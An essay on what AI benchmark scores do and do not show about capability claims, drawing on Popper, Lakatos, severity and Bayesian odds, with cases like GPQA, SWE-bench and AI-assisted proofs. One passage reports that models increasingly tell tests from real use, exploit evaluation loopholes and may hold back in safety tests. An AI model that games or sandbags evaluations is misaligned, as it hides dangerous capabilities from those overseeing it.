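# How benchmark results confirm or refute claims about what AI systems can do

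## From a benchmark score to a claim about an AI system

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. David Rein and colleagues released it at the end of 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Specialists in those fields wrote the questions to be hard for anyone else, even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other disciplines got 34% right after spending an average of more than half an hour per question with full web access. Random guessing gives 25%. Experts in the question's field got 65%, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 39%.

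Models have since come close to a perfect score. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that runs the tests itself, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions. Vals AI has stopped giving the test to new models because, according to its *GPQA Diamond*, scores have saturated, meaning they are too tightly clustered near the top to distinguish the leading models.

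Few people would dispute that these systems are good at GPQA questions, but developers have used GPQA scores to make broader claims. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the post that launched the model of that name in June 2024, announced a new standard in "graduate-level reasoning" and cited GPQA as the evidence. In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* credited Gemini 3 Pro with "PhD-level reasoning", citing 91.9% on GPQA's hardest questions and a top score on a second exam. Both companies have also described the same results as measures of knowledge. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, the technical document for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels GPQA "graduate level science knowledge", and a Google DeepMind results table for Gemini 3 Pro lists the 91.9% under "Scientific knowledge". The addendum also labels MMLU, an older exam in 57 subjects, "general reasoning",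 although the launch post had called it a test of knowledge.

The scores themselves look sound. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared the GPQA scores reported by eight developers with results from its own runs and found no significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. It is still an open question whether a score justifies a capability claim, a statement that a system can or cannot do a kind of thing beyond the items that testers scored it on. This matters because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and so whether its developer takes on heavier legal duties.

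*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, applied this approach to the 87% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, again under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might use that score to judge whether Claude can write a research paper, and another to judge whether it can help with high-school homework, though both would be relying on the same 448 questions. Reuel doubts that the questions capture graduate-level reasoning at all, since they are multiple-choice and cover three subjects. Rein and colleagues originally made them to study how people might supervise AI systems on questions that the supervisors cannot answer themselves.

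### What goes into the number

A benchmark score depends on four things: the items, which are the individual questions or tasks; the rule for marking answers; the model; and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, amount of computing and other means that testers use to get the model's best performance.

GPQA has three nested versions, which *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists as having 546, 448 and 198 questions. Developers usually report results on the smallest, GPQA Diamond, which keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The experts' score of 65%, which Artificial Analysis prints beside the Diamond questions, comes from a larger set, so it doesn't show that models outscore experts by thirty points on Diamond. The selection rule almost guarantees that the original checkers would score 100% on Diamond, and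 a new panel of experts would probably score between 65% and 100%. Diamond is also small enough that each question is worth about half a percentage point, so GPT-6 Astra's scores of 96.3% on one reasoning setting and 96.1% on another differ by less than one question. That gap is also much smaller than the standard error of Epoch AI's own GPQA runs, which Epoch AI puts at roughly two to three points.

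The marking rule for GPQA compares one letter with the answer key, so luck contributes to every score. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Under these assumptions, GPT-4's 39% corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers. The options also help define the question. When *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) turned GPQA Diamond into open-ended questions, some items had many right answers. In one item on energy levels, any value well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts is correct, and the original has a single right answer only because just one of the four options meets that condition. Without the options, a marker needs a criterion instead of a letter, and a model can no longer find the answer by elimination.

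A benchmark score can depend heavily on elicitation, which includes the tools and token limits a model is given. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, when it worked without tools, and 45.8% when Google DeepMind let it search the web and run code. Few reports describe their test conditions as fully as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which documents a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model may run Python code and use up to one million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, but it must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A model that gives no answer scores zero, even if it would have finished with twice as many tokens.

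A claim based on a benchmark score should include even the format in which testers presented the problems. In ARC puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, at a computing cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle by one estimate. Melanie Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the testers had translated the colours into digits and given o3 the grids as text. Models of that generation did much worse with pictures.

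### Five kinds of claim

The most modest conclusion from a benchmark score is that, under the same conditions, the model would get roughly the same share right on further questions from the same source. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting accuracy on new GPQA questions from accuracy on the old ones. This is a sampling claim, and anyone who can commission new questions can check it.

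A claim that a model "can do X" means that at least one way of asking succeeds. People make this kind of claim when they say that a model can answer graduate-level science questions, without mentioning the multiple-choice format. One prompt that works is enough, even if others fail, but it has to work reliably, since random guessing gets about a quarter of GPQA questions right. The claim can be true even if success is expensive. For example, o3 could solve ARC puzzles at thousands of dollars each, which is worth knowing but of little use to someone with a budget of ten cents.

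"Cannot do X" means that a system fails with every prompt, tool and budget, including those that nobody has tried. FrontierMath supplied an example in early 2025. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, records that OpenAI announced two very different scores for its o3-mini model, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, and that Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. The higher score may have come from more computing, tools, surrounding software or a majority vote over many attempts, but outsiders did not know which. Someone who had seen only the low scores might have said that o3-mini could not solve a quarter of the problems. One better set-up would make that claim false, whereas the low scores did not refute the claim that it could. The falsificationist account builds on this asymmetry. Whether the public could get the higher result from o3-mini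 is a separate question, because Epoch AI's evaluators saw no publicly available way to do so.

Claims about reasoning are claims about a construct, the unobserved attribute that a test-maker wants to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs from criteria, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's exercises. Saying that a model reasons means that something about it explains its success on the test items and would also bring success on other tasks that require the same thing. The broadest GPQA claim they examine, that AI systems have general reasoning abilities that extend beyond current human specialisms, is of this type. They note that nobody has established whether GPQA measures scientific reasoning or knowledge of the field and memorisation. Anthropic's and Google's labels for the benchmark are inconsistent on the same point.

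Some evidence supports the reasoning label. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes a big jump in GPQA scores around the time of OpenAI's o1, an early model that worked through a problem at length before answering. If the questions required only recall, the extra working should have helped less. The jump supports the view that steps of inference help with GPQA questions, but it gives no direct reason to expect the same model to design a good experiment, and it does not justify the word "general".

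The claim that a model is safe to deploy needs the most support. It means that, in the conditions in which people will use the model, no way of asking, and nothing the model does unasked, leads to unacceptable harm. This includes a claim that the model "cannot" or "will not" do something for each danger considered, and a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which no benchmark can supply. Developers often argue for safety by comparing a new model with an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new alignment properties of concern. Fable 5 was already on general release, and Anthropic had assessed it as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions). Whatever was right or wrong in that earlier assessment carries over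 to the comparison. Tests can also leave a developer unable to claim that a model is safe. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

### What every reading takes for granted

A score counts for or against any of these claims only if certain auxiliary assumptions, separate from the claim itself, also hold. At least five such assumptions come up often.

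One is that there is no contamination, meaning that neither the test items nor their answers are in the model's training data. If they are, a high score may reflect memory of the answers. Mitchell thinks this happens rather often, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives contamination as one reason why SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming, stopped being a useful measure of that skill.

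Readers also assume that the answer key is correct, which is a risky assumption for hard benchmarks. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Benchmarks in other subjects contain errors too. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a method for directing expert reviewers to questions that may be faulty in nine widely used benchmarks. At its best, 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty.

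Bad keys can raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected working code over details missing from the instructions. Others had tests that checked so little that half-finished code passed. The best models had by then reached 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% of tasks that were sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

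Adequate elicitation is the assumption that the testers got the model to perform roughly as well as it can. It matters most when the score is low. A high score requires a separate assumption, that the test items represent the wider field the claim covers. GPQA Diamond's questions do not represent graduate science as a whole, because its makers chose them to separate specialists from everyone else. Unrepresentative questions are less of a problem when testing people, because a person who can answer hard physics questions can nearly always count the objects in a photograph. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading AI systems answered expert-level questions in science and mathematics but still struggled with tasks such as counting objects in an image. Even the user in Reuel's example, who wants help only with high-school homework and trusts a graduate-level score to cover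 it, relies on a pattern that holds for people but may not hold for AI systems.

Last, readers assume that a model performs in a test as it would when something real depended on the answer. An examiner can usually assume that a student wants to pass, but the equivalent assumption about AI systems has become less safe, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Exploiting a loophole can raise a model's score, while holding back can lower it. Holding back is the greater concern in a safety test because a low score is taken as reassuring.

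Three accounts of evidence raise different questions about inferring a claim from a score. A falsificationist asks whether the result could have refuted the claim. If Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 40% on GPQA instead of 87%, would Anthropic have concluded that it does not reason at graduate level, or would someone have attributed the low score to the prompt? A Bayesian asks how much the result should change our confidence in the claim, which depends on how likely a model that knew a lot of science but reasoned poorly would be to score 87%. Someone who holds the interpretive account, which comes from validity theory in educational and psychological testing, asks which interpretation of the score has been argued for. On this account, "graduate-level science knowledge" and "graduate-level reasoning" are different interpretations of a GPQA score, and each needs its own argument.

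## The falsificationist account: a claim must risk refutation

In his lecture *Science*, Karl Popper (1957) recalls his unease in the Vienna of 1919 about theories that seemed to explain everything. One was the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Adler's admirers liked that the theory fitted every case. Popper came to see this as its weakness, because behaviour could not support a theory that no behaviour could count against.

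Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, could have failed. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition reported the shift. If the photographs had clearly shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper points out that everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift, though he concedes in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the effect. He concludes that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not already hold the theory would expect to fail.

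A developer takes little risk by predicting that its next model will beat the last one on GPQA, since sceptics expect that too. It takes a greater risk by predicting that the model will do just as well on questions that specialists write after its training ends, because anyone who thinks the model has memorised the published questions expects a drop.

For Popper, falsifiability is a property of a statement's logical form. A statement is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one possible report of an observation, whether or not anyone ever makes that observation. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, whereas "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is compatible with any weather. A falsifiable statement may well be true, and an unfalsifiable one still has meaning and may help science, as early speculation about atoms did. The claim that a model has some capacity for scientific reasoning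 is compatible with any GPQA score from 0 to 100%. But a score of 169 or lower would refute the claim that the model will answer at least 170 of the next 200 questions correctly with a stated prompt and token limit.

Popper called a claim that has survived serious attempts to refute it "corroborated". He did not think that survival made a claim true, or even probable, so his account gives no number for how confident to be in it. Corroboration is a record of how the claim has done so far, and its degree depends more on the severity of the tests than on their number. Popper judged Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge better corroborated than "all crows are black", even though people have seen a great many black crows and made rather few measurements of the charge. By the same reasoning, another thousand questions of a type that a model already answers easily add little to a claim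 about its scientific ability, while a few questions of a new type may add a lot.

### "Can" and "cannot"

No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes it. One white raven also proves the claim "There are white ravens", which no search can refute because nobody can look everywhere at all times. Popper therefore classed purely existential statements as non-empirical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of a statement wrongly classed as scientific under verifiability, the rival criterion of his day.

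The claim that a model can do something is existential, since it means that some prompt, tool or budget works, while the claim that it cannot is universal. If neither side adds detail, then by Popper's criterion the sceptic's "cannot" is science and the enthusiast's "can" is speculation, whichever of them is right. The enthusiast can make the claim testable by adding detail. Popper's example is hafnium, element 72. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties, which gave them something specific to look for. Similarly, a claim that a model can solve graduate physics problems becomes testable once someone names the prompt, the tools, the budget and the expected success rate.

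It is harder to tell what would refute the claim that a model reasons. If the claim means that the model reasons correctly whenever a task requires it, one mistake refutes it, but no human would meet that standard either. If it means that the model sometimes reasons, hardly any result could count against it. Developers who announce "graduate-level reasoning" presumably mean something in between, such as a success rate over a range of tasks, but they would have to specify both before a low score could refute their claim.

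Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the bold claim that no machine will ever match human general intelligence. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of human intelligence, because it arises from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings. Such systems keep changing in ways that make past data a poor guide, whereas machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training data. They call their claim "modal and universal", and a single machine with general intelligence would refute it.

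In form, then, the claim is as risky as Popper could want, but it is hard to say what observation would show that a machine had general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that learning systems will never acquire models that stay reliable as conditions keep shifting. They are equally confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects such reliability without developers optimising for it. If they are right about evaluations, no evaluation could refute their claim about learning systems. Yet they also expect evaluations with held-out and constantly renewed data to provide evidence that machines will not become intelligent. Popper would not have called such an evaluation a test, since it could support the claim but never count against it. They are more careful about existing benchmarks, writing that the flaws in these weaken the case for general intelligence in machines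 but do not amount to a case against its possibility.

### When a prediction fails

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in 1906 that a physical hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of physics. Suppose a claim T and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ jointly imply a prediction P. If P turns out false, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we cannot deduce which from P's failure alone.

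Suppose someone claims that a model reasons about science at graduate level and predicts that it will score above 80% on a new set of questions, but it scores 40%. The claim may be false, but the answer key may also be wrong, the prompt unclear or the token limit too low. Sometimes the test is at fault. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. Landgrebe and Smith report that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and that some of the tests rejected working code.

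Likewise, one success refutes "no model can do this" only if the model had not already seen the answer, the model did not succeed by luck, and the marker was right to accept its response. The logical asymmetry between "can" and "cannot" claims remains, but in practice a score alone refutes neither.

Popper agreed with Duhem that a failed prediction counts against the whole set of premises, and wrote that a researcher has to guess which one to change. He also accepted that anyone can protect any theory forever by adding an assumption after the event, changing a definition or doubting the experimenter's competence. Logic does not forbid these moves, so he proposed rules of method to forbid them.

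One of Popper's rules allows a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory as a whole easier to refute. Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle met this standard because it ruled out arrangements of electrons that atomic theory would otherwise have allowed. Popper's example of a violation was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that objects shrink as they move, which he thought only reconciled theory with an experiment that had contradicted it. He later admitted that he had been wrong, because the suggestion does have testable consequences. People arguing about a new benchmark result will also sometimes misjudge whether an assumption is an ad hoc rescue.

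His rule still sorts many excuses. "The prompt was bad" is ad hoc if it ends there. It becomes respectable when the person who offers it names a better prompt and predicts what the model will score with it on fresh questions, because that prediction can also fail. (Bayesians deal with Duhem's problem differently, by asking how probable each assumption was before the result came in.)

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists are often right to keep a promising theory through several failed predictions. He judged whole research programmes, sequences of theories that share a core of ideas. When a prediction fails, supporters of a programme keep the core and adjust the auxiliary assumptions around it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they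 only explain away known facts. Newtonian astronomy shows the difference. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. When Mercury strayed, some of them assumed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

### Moving the goalposts

AI sceptics and enthusiasts accuse each other of moving the goalposts. Sceptics supposedly name a task that machines cannot do and, once a machine does it, say it never required intelligence. Enthusiasts supposedly blame every failure on the prompt or an outdated model. Popper's and Lakatos's rules give some way to check these accusations.

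One sceptical explanation of high scores on SWE-bench Verified was that models had seen the solutions. This was a good explanation by Popper's standard, because it implied that scores would fall on unfamiliar code. Results on SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to limit such contamination, seemed to support the explanation. Leading models scored about 23% at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith use this gap as evidence but caution that the new tasks were also longer and harder.

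But the best models later reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. A sceptic could point to the roughly 30% of its tasks that OpenAI judged to be broken. That reply is not ad hoc, since it has independent evidence, but it does not explain enough, because even a model that passed every broken task would have had to solve roughly 72% of the sound ones to reach 80.3%. The sceptic would need a further assumption, for example that the new test had leaked as well, and would then have to make a prediction about the next test. If each new benchmark starts low and climbs, and the sceptic explains each climb only afterwards, the sceptic's programme is degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

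Enthusiasts can likewise defend a claim by blaming a low score on poor elicitation. When OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 11% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's run, someone could have said that a better set-up would raise the score. Outsiders can check that defence if its proponent specifies the set-up and the expected score. But if someone says "the next model will manage it" without giving a date or a score, no failure by any existing model could count against the claim.

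Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. There is plenty of evidence for this in benchmarking. But if a sceptic used it to explain every high score, no high score could refute the explanation, just as no behaviour could refute Adler's explanations in terms of feelings of inferiority. The explanation has to come with a prediction, for example that the model will do much worse on a private test of the same skill, one that no developer has been able to optimise for.

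Researchers can replace a benchmark without moving the goalposts. GPQA no longer separates the leading models, so a harder test is the obvious response. Popper's rule applies when researchers change the definitions in a theory. He allowed this, but he counted the result as a new theory, which they had to test afresh. If a sceptic once held that nothing could score 90% on GPQA without reasoning, and now holds that recall is enough, the new view may be correct, but the sceptic should still admit that the old one failed. Likewise, an enthusiast who defined general intelligence by a test that models have since passed, and who now finds that they cannot do a clerk's job, should admit that the original definition failed.

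It is easier to hold people to this requirement if they say in advance which results would count against their claims. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. If a developer infers from low scores on easy tests that a model is below a risk threshold, it must say which combination of results would have put the model above it. The standard also encourages developers to register these interpretations before running the tests.

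Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's rules set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme can recover, so nobody can prove that it is irrational to stay with it a little longer. Lakatos replied that supporters may stay as long as they keep an honest public record of their failures, but this gives a funder or a regulator no rule for when to stop listening.

### How severe was the test?

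A claim about a success rate never strictly contradicts a score. A model that is right 80% of the time could, by very bad luck, miss a hundred questions in a row. Popper saw that all statements of probability have this problem, and proposed that scientists agree to ignore extreme improbabilities. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the idea of a severe test by defining severity as something people can calculate, the probability that a test would have given a worse result for the claim if the claim were false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies her idea to the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend and not something else, and proposes a test that would probably detect algorithms for which the claim is false.

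Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of questions right, and someone claims that its true accuracy, over all questions of that kind, is above 80%. The severity is the probability that the model would score below 90% if its true accuracy were exactly 80%, the highest value at which the claim is false. On a 20-question test, a model with 80% accuracy gets at least 18 right (90%) about 21% of the time, so the severity is about 0.79. On a 100-question test, it gets at least 90 right only about 0.6% of the time, so the severity is about 0.99.

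Severity belongs to a claim and a result together, so a test that is severe for a modest claim can be weak for a stronger one:

| Claim after a score of 90% | Severity, 20 questions | Severity, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy is above 80% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| True accuracy is above 85% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| True accuracy is above 90% | 0.32 | 0.42 |

These figures assume that the questions are a random sample of their kind and that the model answers each one independently, without having seen it before. If the model has memorised half of the answers and has 80% accuracy on the rest, its expected score is 90%. The severity for the claim that its true accuracy is above 80% then drops to about 0.32 with 20 questions and 0.42 with 100. If it has memorised 90% of the answers, it cannot score below 90% however poor it is at new questions, and the severity is zero for both tests. Adding questions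 reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of a leak, if the same proportion of the questions has leaked.

Unlike Popper, Mayo treats a severe pass as a positive reason to accept the claim. That reason is only as good as the list of ways the claim might be false. The severity of 0.99 in the table accounts only for bad luck in the choice of questions. Reporting it as the severity of the whole test assumes that there were no leaked questions, errors in the answer key or loopholes. The reverse case, in which a model passes a safety test without a single failure, requires a separate calculation.

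### Mossel's charge that claims of reasoning are not refutable

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, uses Popper to criticize much of the current literature on scientific discovery by AI. Mossel, a mathematician, contrasts the account that language models reason from what they have read to new results with the account that they retrieve other people's work and present it without credit, which in science is plagiarism. Which account a proof supports depends on whether the training data contains something very similar. Because outsiders cannot check the training data, Mossel concludes that claims of reasoning by language models do not satisfy Popper's principle.

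He gives four reasons. Outsiders cannot search the training data, where a result might appear in another language or formulation. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Scientists who announce a discovery generally leave out the transcript of their work with the model, so readers cannot tell how much the scientists supplied in their prompts. And failed attempts mostly go unreported, which makes the successes look more typical than they are. Readers also don't learn what the same people could have done in the same time without AI. Mossel also describes how an old result can pass for a new one without anybody lying. The user reads in the model's output that it searched and found nothing similar, and then announces the result as new.

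For any discovery that people attribute to an AI system, he wants four things made public:

- the exact code used to train the model;
- the full training data, in a form that people can search;
- the model's architecture and weights;
- the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

He thinks the data matters most and the log is the easiest to provide. No major commercial model meets the demand for data, though he notes that IBM has released the data, training procedure and weights of its Granite models.

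One reply is that Mossel confuses falsifiability with reproducibility. He writes that refutability requires full disclosure, but for Popper it depends on a claim's logical form. "Nothing in the training data contains this proof" is a universal statement, and a single document containing the proof would refute it, even if the company keeps the data private. "The model must have copied it from somewhere" is an existential statement, and nobody can refute it without the data. By Popper's criterion, then, only the claim of novelty is scientific.

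Mossel could answer that Popper asked for more than logical form before he would treat a theory as refuted. He also wanted an effect that others could reproduce, which is hard to get from a model that changes every few weeks. This is a fair point about testing, and severity expresses it better than refutability does. If a model had copied an obscure lemma, people would often be unlikely to find the source, so the fact that nobody has found one is weak support for the claim that the lemma is new.

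Mossel's own examples also suggest that critics can make some progress in testing claims without the four disclosures. DeepMind announced that AlphaTensor had found new algorithms for multiplying matrices, and two mathematicians then found some of them with standard search methods. Chemists examined the 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by a system called GNoME and judged a significant portion to be unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. When researchers changed the names and numbers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models' performance collapsed, by Mossel's account. The critics checked the outputs or made new questions, and did not need to search the training data.

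### New mathematics as a reply

The retrieval objection is weakest when no answer existed for the model to retrieve. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed within any small enough region. The conjecture held that another polynomial map must then reverse it everywhere. Fortune (2026) reports that the determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 at every point, yet the map sends three different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it.

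The Jacobian conjecture was a universal claim, so one example refuted it. Duhem's problem hardly arises here, because the only assumptions are that the algebra is right and that the statement is the one people had in mind. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently verified the map in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step.

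Specialists had wanted such an example for decades, so if an equivalent map had been in print, somebody would probably have recognised it. The claim of novelty has therefore passed a much more severe test than it would for an obscure lemma, though such a map may have lain unnoticed in some paper that Claude had read. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports that a couple of days after the discovery he asked Claude what mathematicians used to believe about the conjecture, and it replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This is a small piece of evidence that the answer was not in the training data, though a model can also fail to recall something that it has read.

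The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a stronger case. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, another proof-checking language. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that all 175,187 files compile, that the theorem they prove is the original hypothesis and that the proof relies on no unproven extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

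Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that humans and AI might settle it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A prediction that mathematicians working with AI would solve the greatest open problems within the year would therefore have been risky in Popper's sense. The proof also counts against a prediction Landgrebe and Smith made the month before, that machines will be unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. It is less of a threat to their main thesis, which concerns open-ended environments, because a formal proof is not such an environment.

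Neither result shows how a model reached its score on an ordinary benchmark. Even a model that can find a new counterexample may answer a GPQA question from memory, so the retrieval objection still applies to published questions.

The results also leave open how much the humans contributed. For the Jacobian counterexample, Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map, which could describe many divisions of labour. Alpöge has written more about the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Alpöge replaced Stepanov's calculus technique, which does not work for whole numbers, with a chain of transformations, and he credits Claude with settling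 the chain's length. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But Alpöge is not an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and he warns that his account of them, which he drew from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

"Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis" and "Alpöge can prove it with Claude" are different claims, and the Lean files verify only the second. Mossel's demand for the log of prompts and responses therefore seems right, even if the demand for the training data is now much weaker. Anthropic disclosed more about an earlier and smaller result on the same function, which Claude reached after staff had asked it to resolve the hypothesis itself. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, gave the vetting to 60 subordinate copies of itself and got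 little from the staff beyond encouragement such as "keep going". That account covers the failed attempts, which Mossel complains of never seeing. Even the encouragement may have mattered, though, since a person who knows when to tell a model to carry on supplies some of the judgement. Anthropic writes that Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts".

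To separate the contributions, someone could give the same model the bare problem, then the problem with Alpöge's idea of the chain, and compare how far it got each time. The model would need to have been trained before 20 November 2026 and to work without web access, because the proof is now public and later models may have been trained on it.

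## The Bayesian account: a result shifts belief by its likelihood ratio

Unlike Popper, Bayesians put a number on how confident anyone should be in a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. They use a theorem of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister, to work out how a new result should change that number.

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 makes odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For a claim C and a result E,

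P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

where P(C | E) is the probability of C given E. The last fraction is the prior odds, which a reader held before the result, and the left-hand side is the posterior odds, which the reader should hold after it. The fraction in between is the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A result that is four times as probable if the claim is true multiplies the odds by four.

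The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this way of revising beliefs conditionalization. A person who learns E drops every possibility that E rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they sum to 1. A result confirms a claim if it should raise the claim's probability, which it does when the likelihood ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 1, even an impressive result has no bearing on the claim.

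Eddington's eclipse photographs fit this account well. Einstein's theory implied that starlight would bend, so the result had a probability of 1 if the theory was true. The likelihood ratio was then 1 divided by the probability of the bending if the theory was false, so it was larger the more surprising the bending would otherwise have been. Bayesians therefore agree with Popper that risky predictions count most, but they derive this from Bayes' theorem. Unlike severity, the ratio also depends on how probable the result is if the claim is true.

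### One score and two readers

Suppose someone claims that a model can reason its way through graduate-level physics problems, and two readers both give the claim a prior probability of 0.3. The model then gets a high score on a published benchmark. Both readers put the probability of a high score at 0.8 if the model has the ability, 0.8 if it lacks the ability but has seen the answers, and 0.05 if it lacks the ability and hasn't seen them. They disagree only about contamination. The trusting reader is sure that the answers were not in the training data. The suspicious reader thinks there is a 50% chance that they were, whether or not the model has the ability.

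For the trusting reader, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 16 gives posterior odds of 6.9, or a probability of 0.87.

The suspicious reader assumes that half of the models without the ability have seen the answers, so the probability of a high score without the ability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. The ratio is then only 0.8/0.425, or about 1.9, and the probability that the model has the ability rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The probability that the answers leaked also rises, from 0.5 to 0.74, because a leak makes a high score more likely.

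Now suppose specialists write new questions of the same kind and difficulty after the model's training ends, and the model does equally well on them. The answers cannot have leaked into its training data, so the ratio is 16 for both readers, as long as the two scores are independent once we know whether the model has the ability. The readers' probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.93. A low score on the new questions would have had a ratio of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and would have left the readers much further apart.

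| Evidence so far | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High score on published questions | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Then a high score on new questions | 0.99 | 0.93 |
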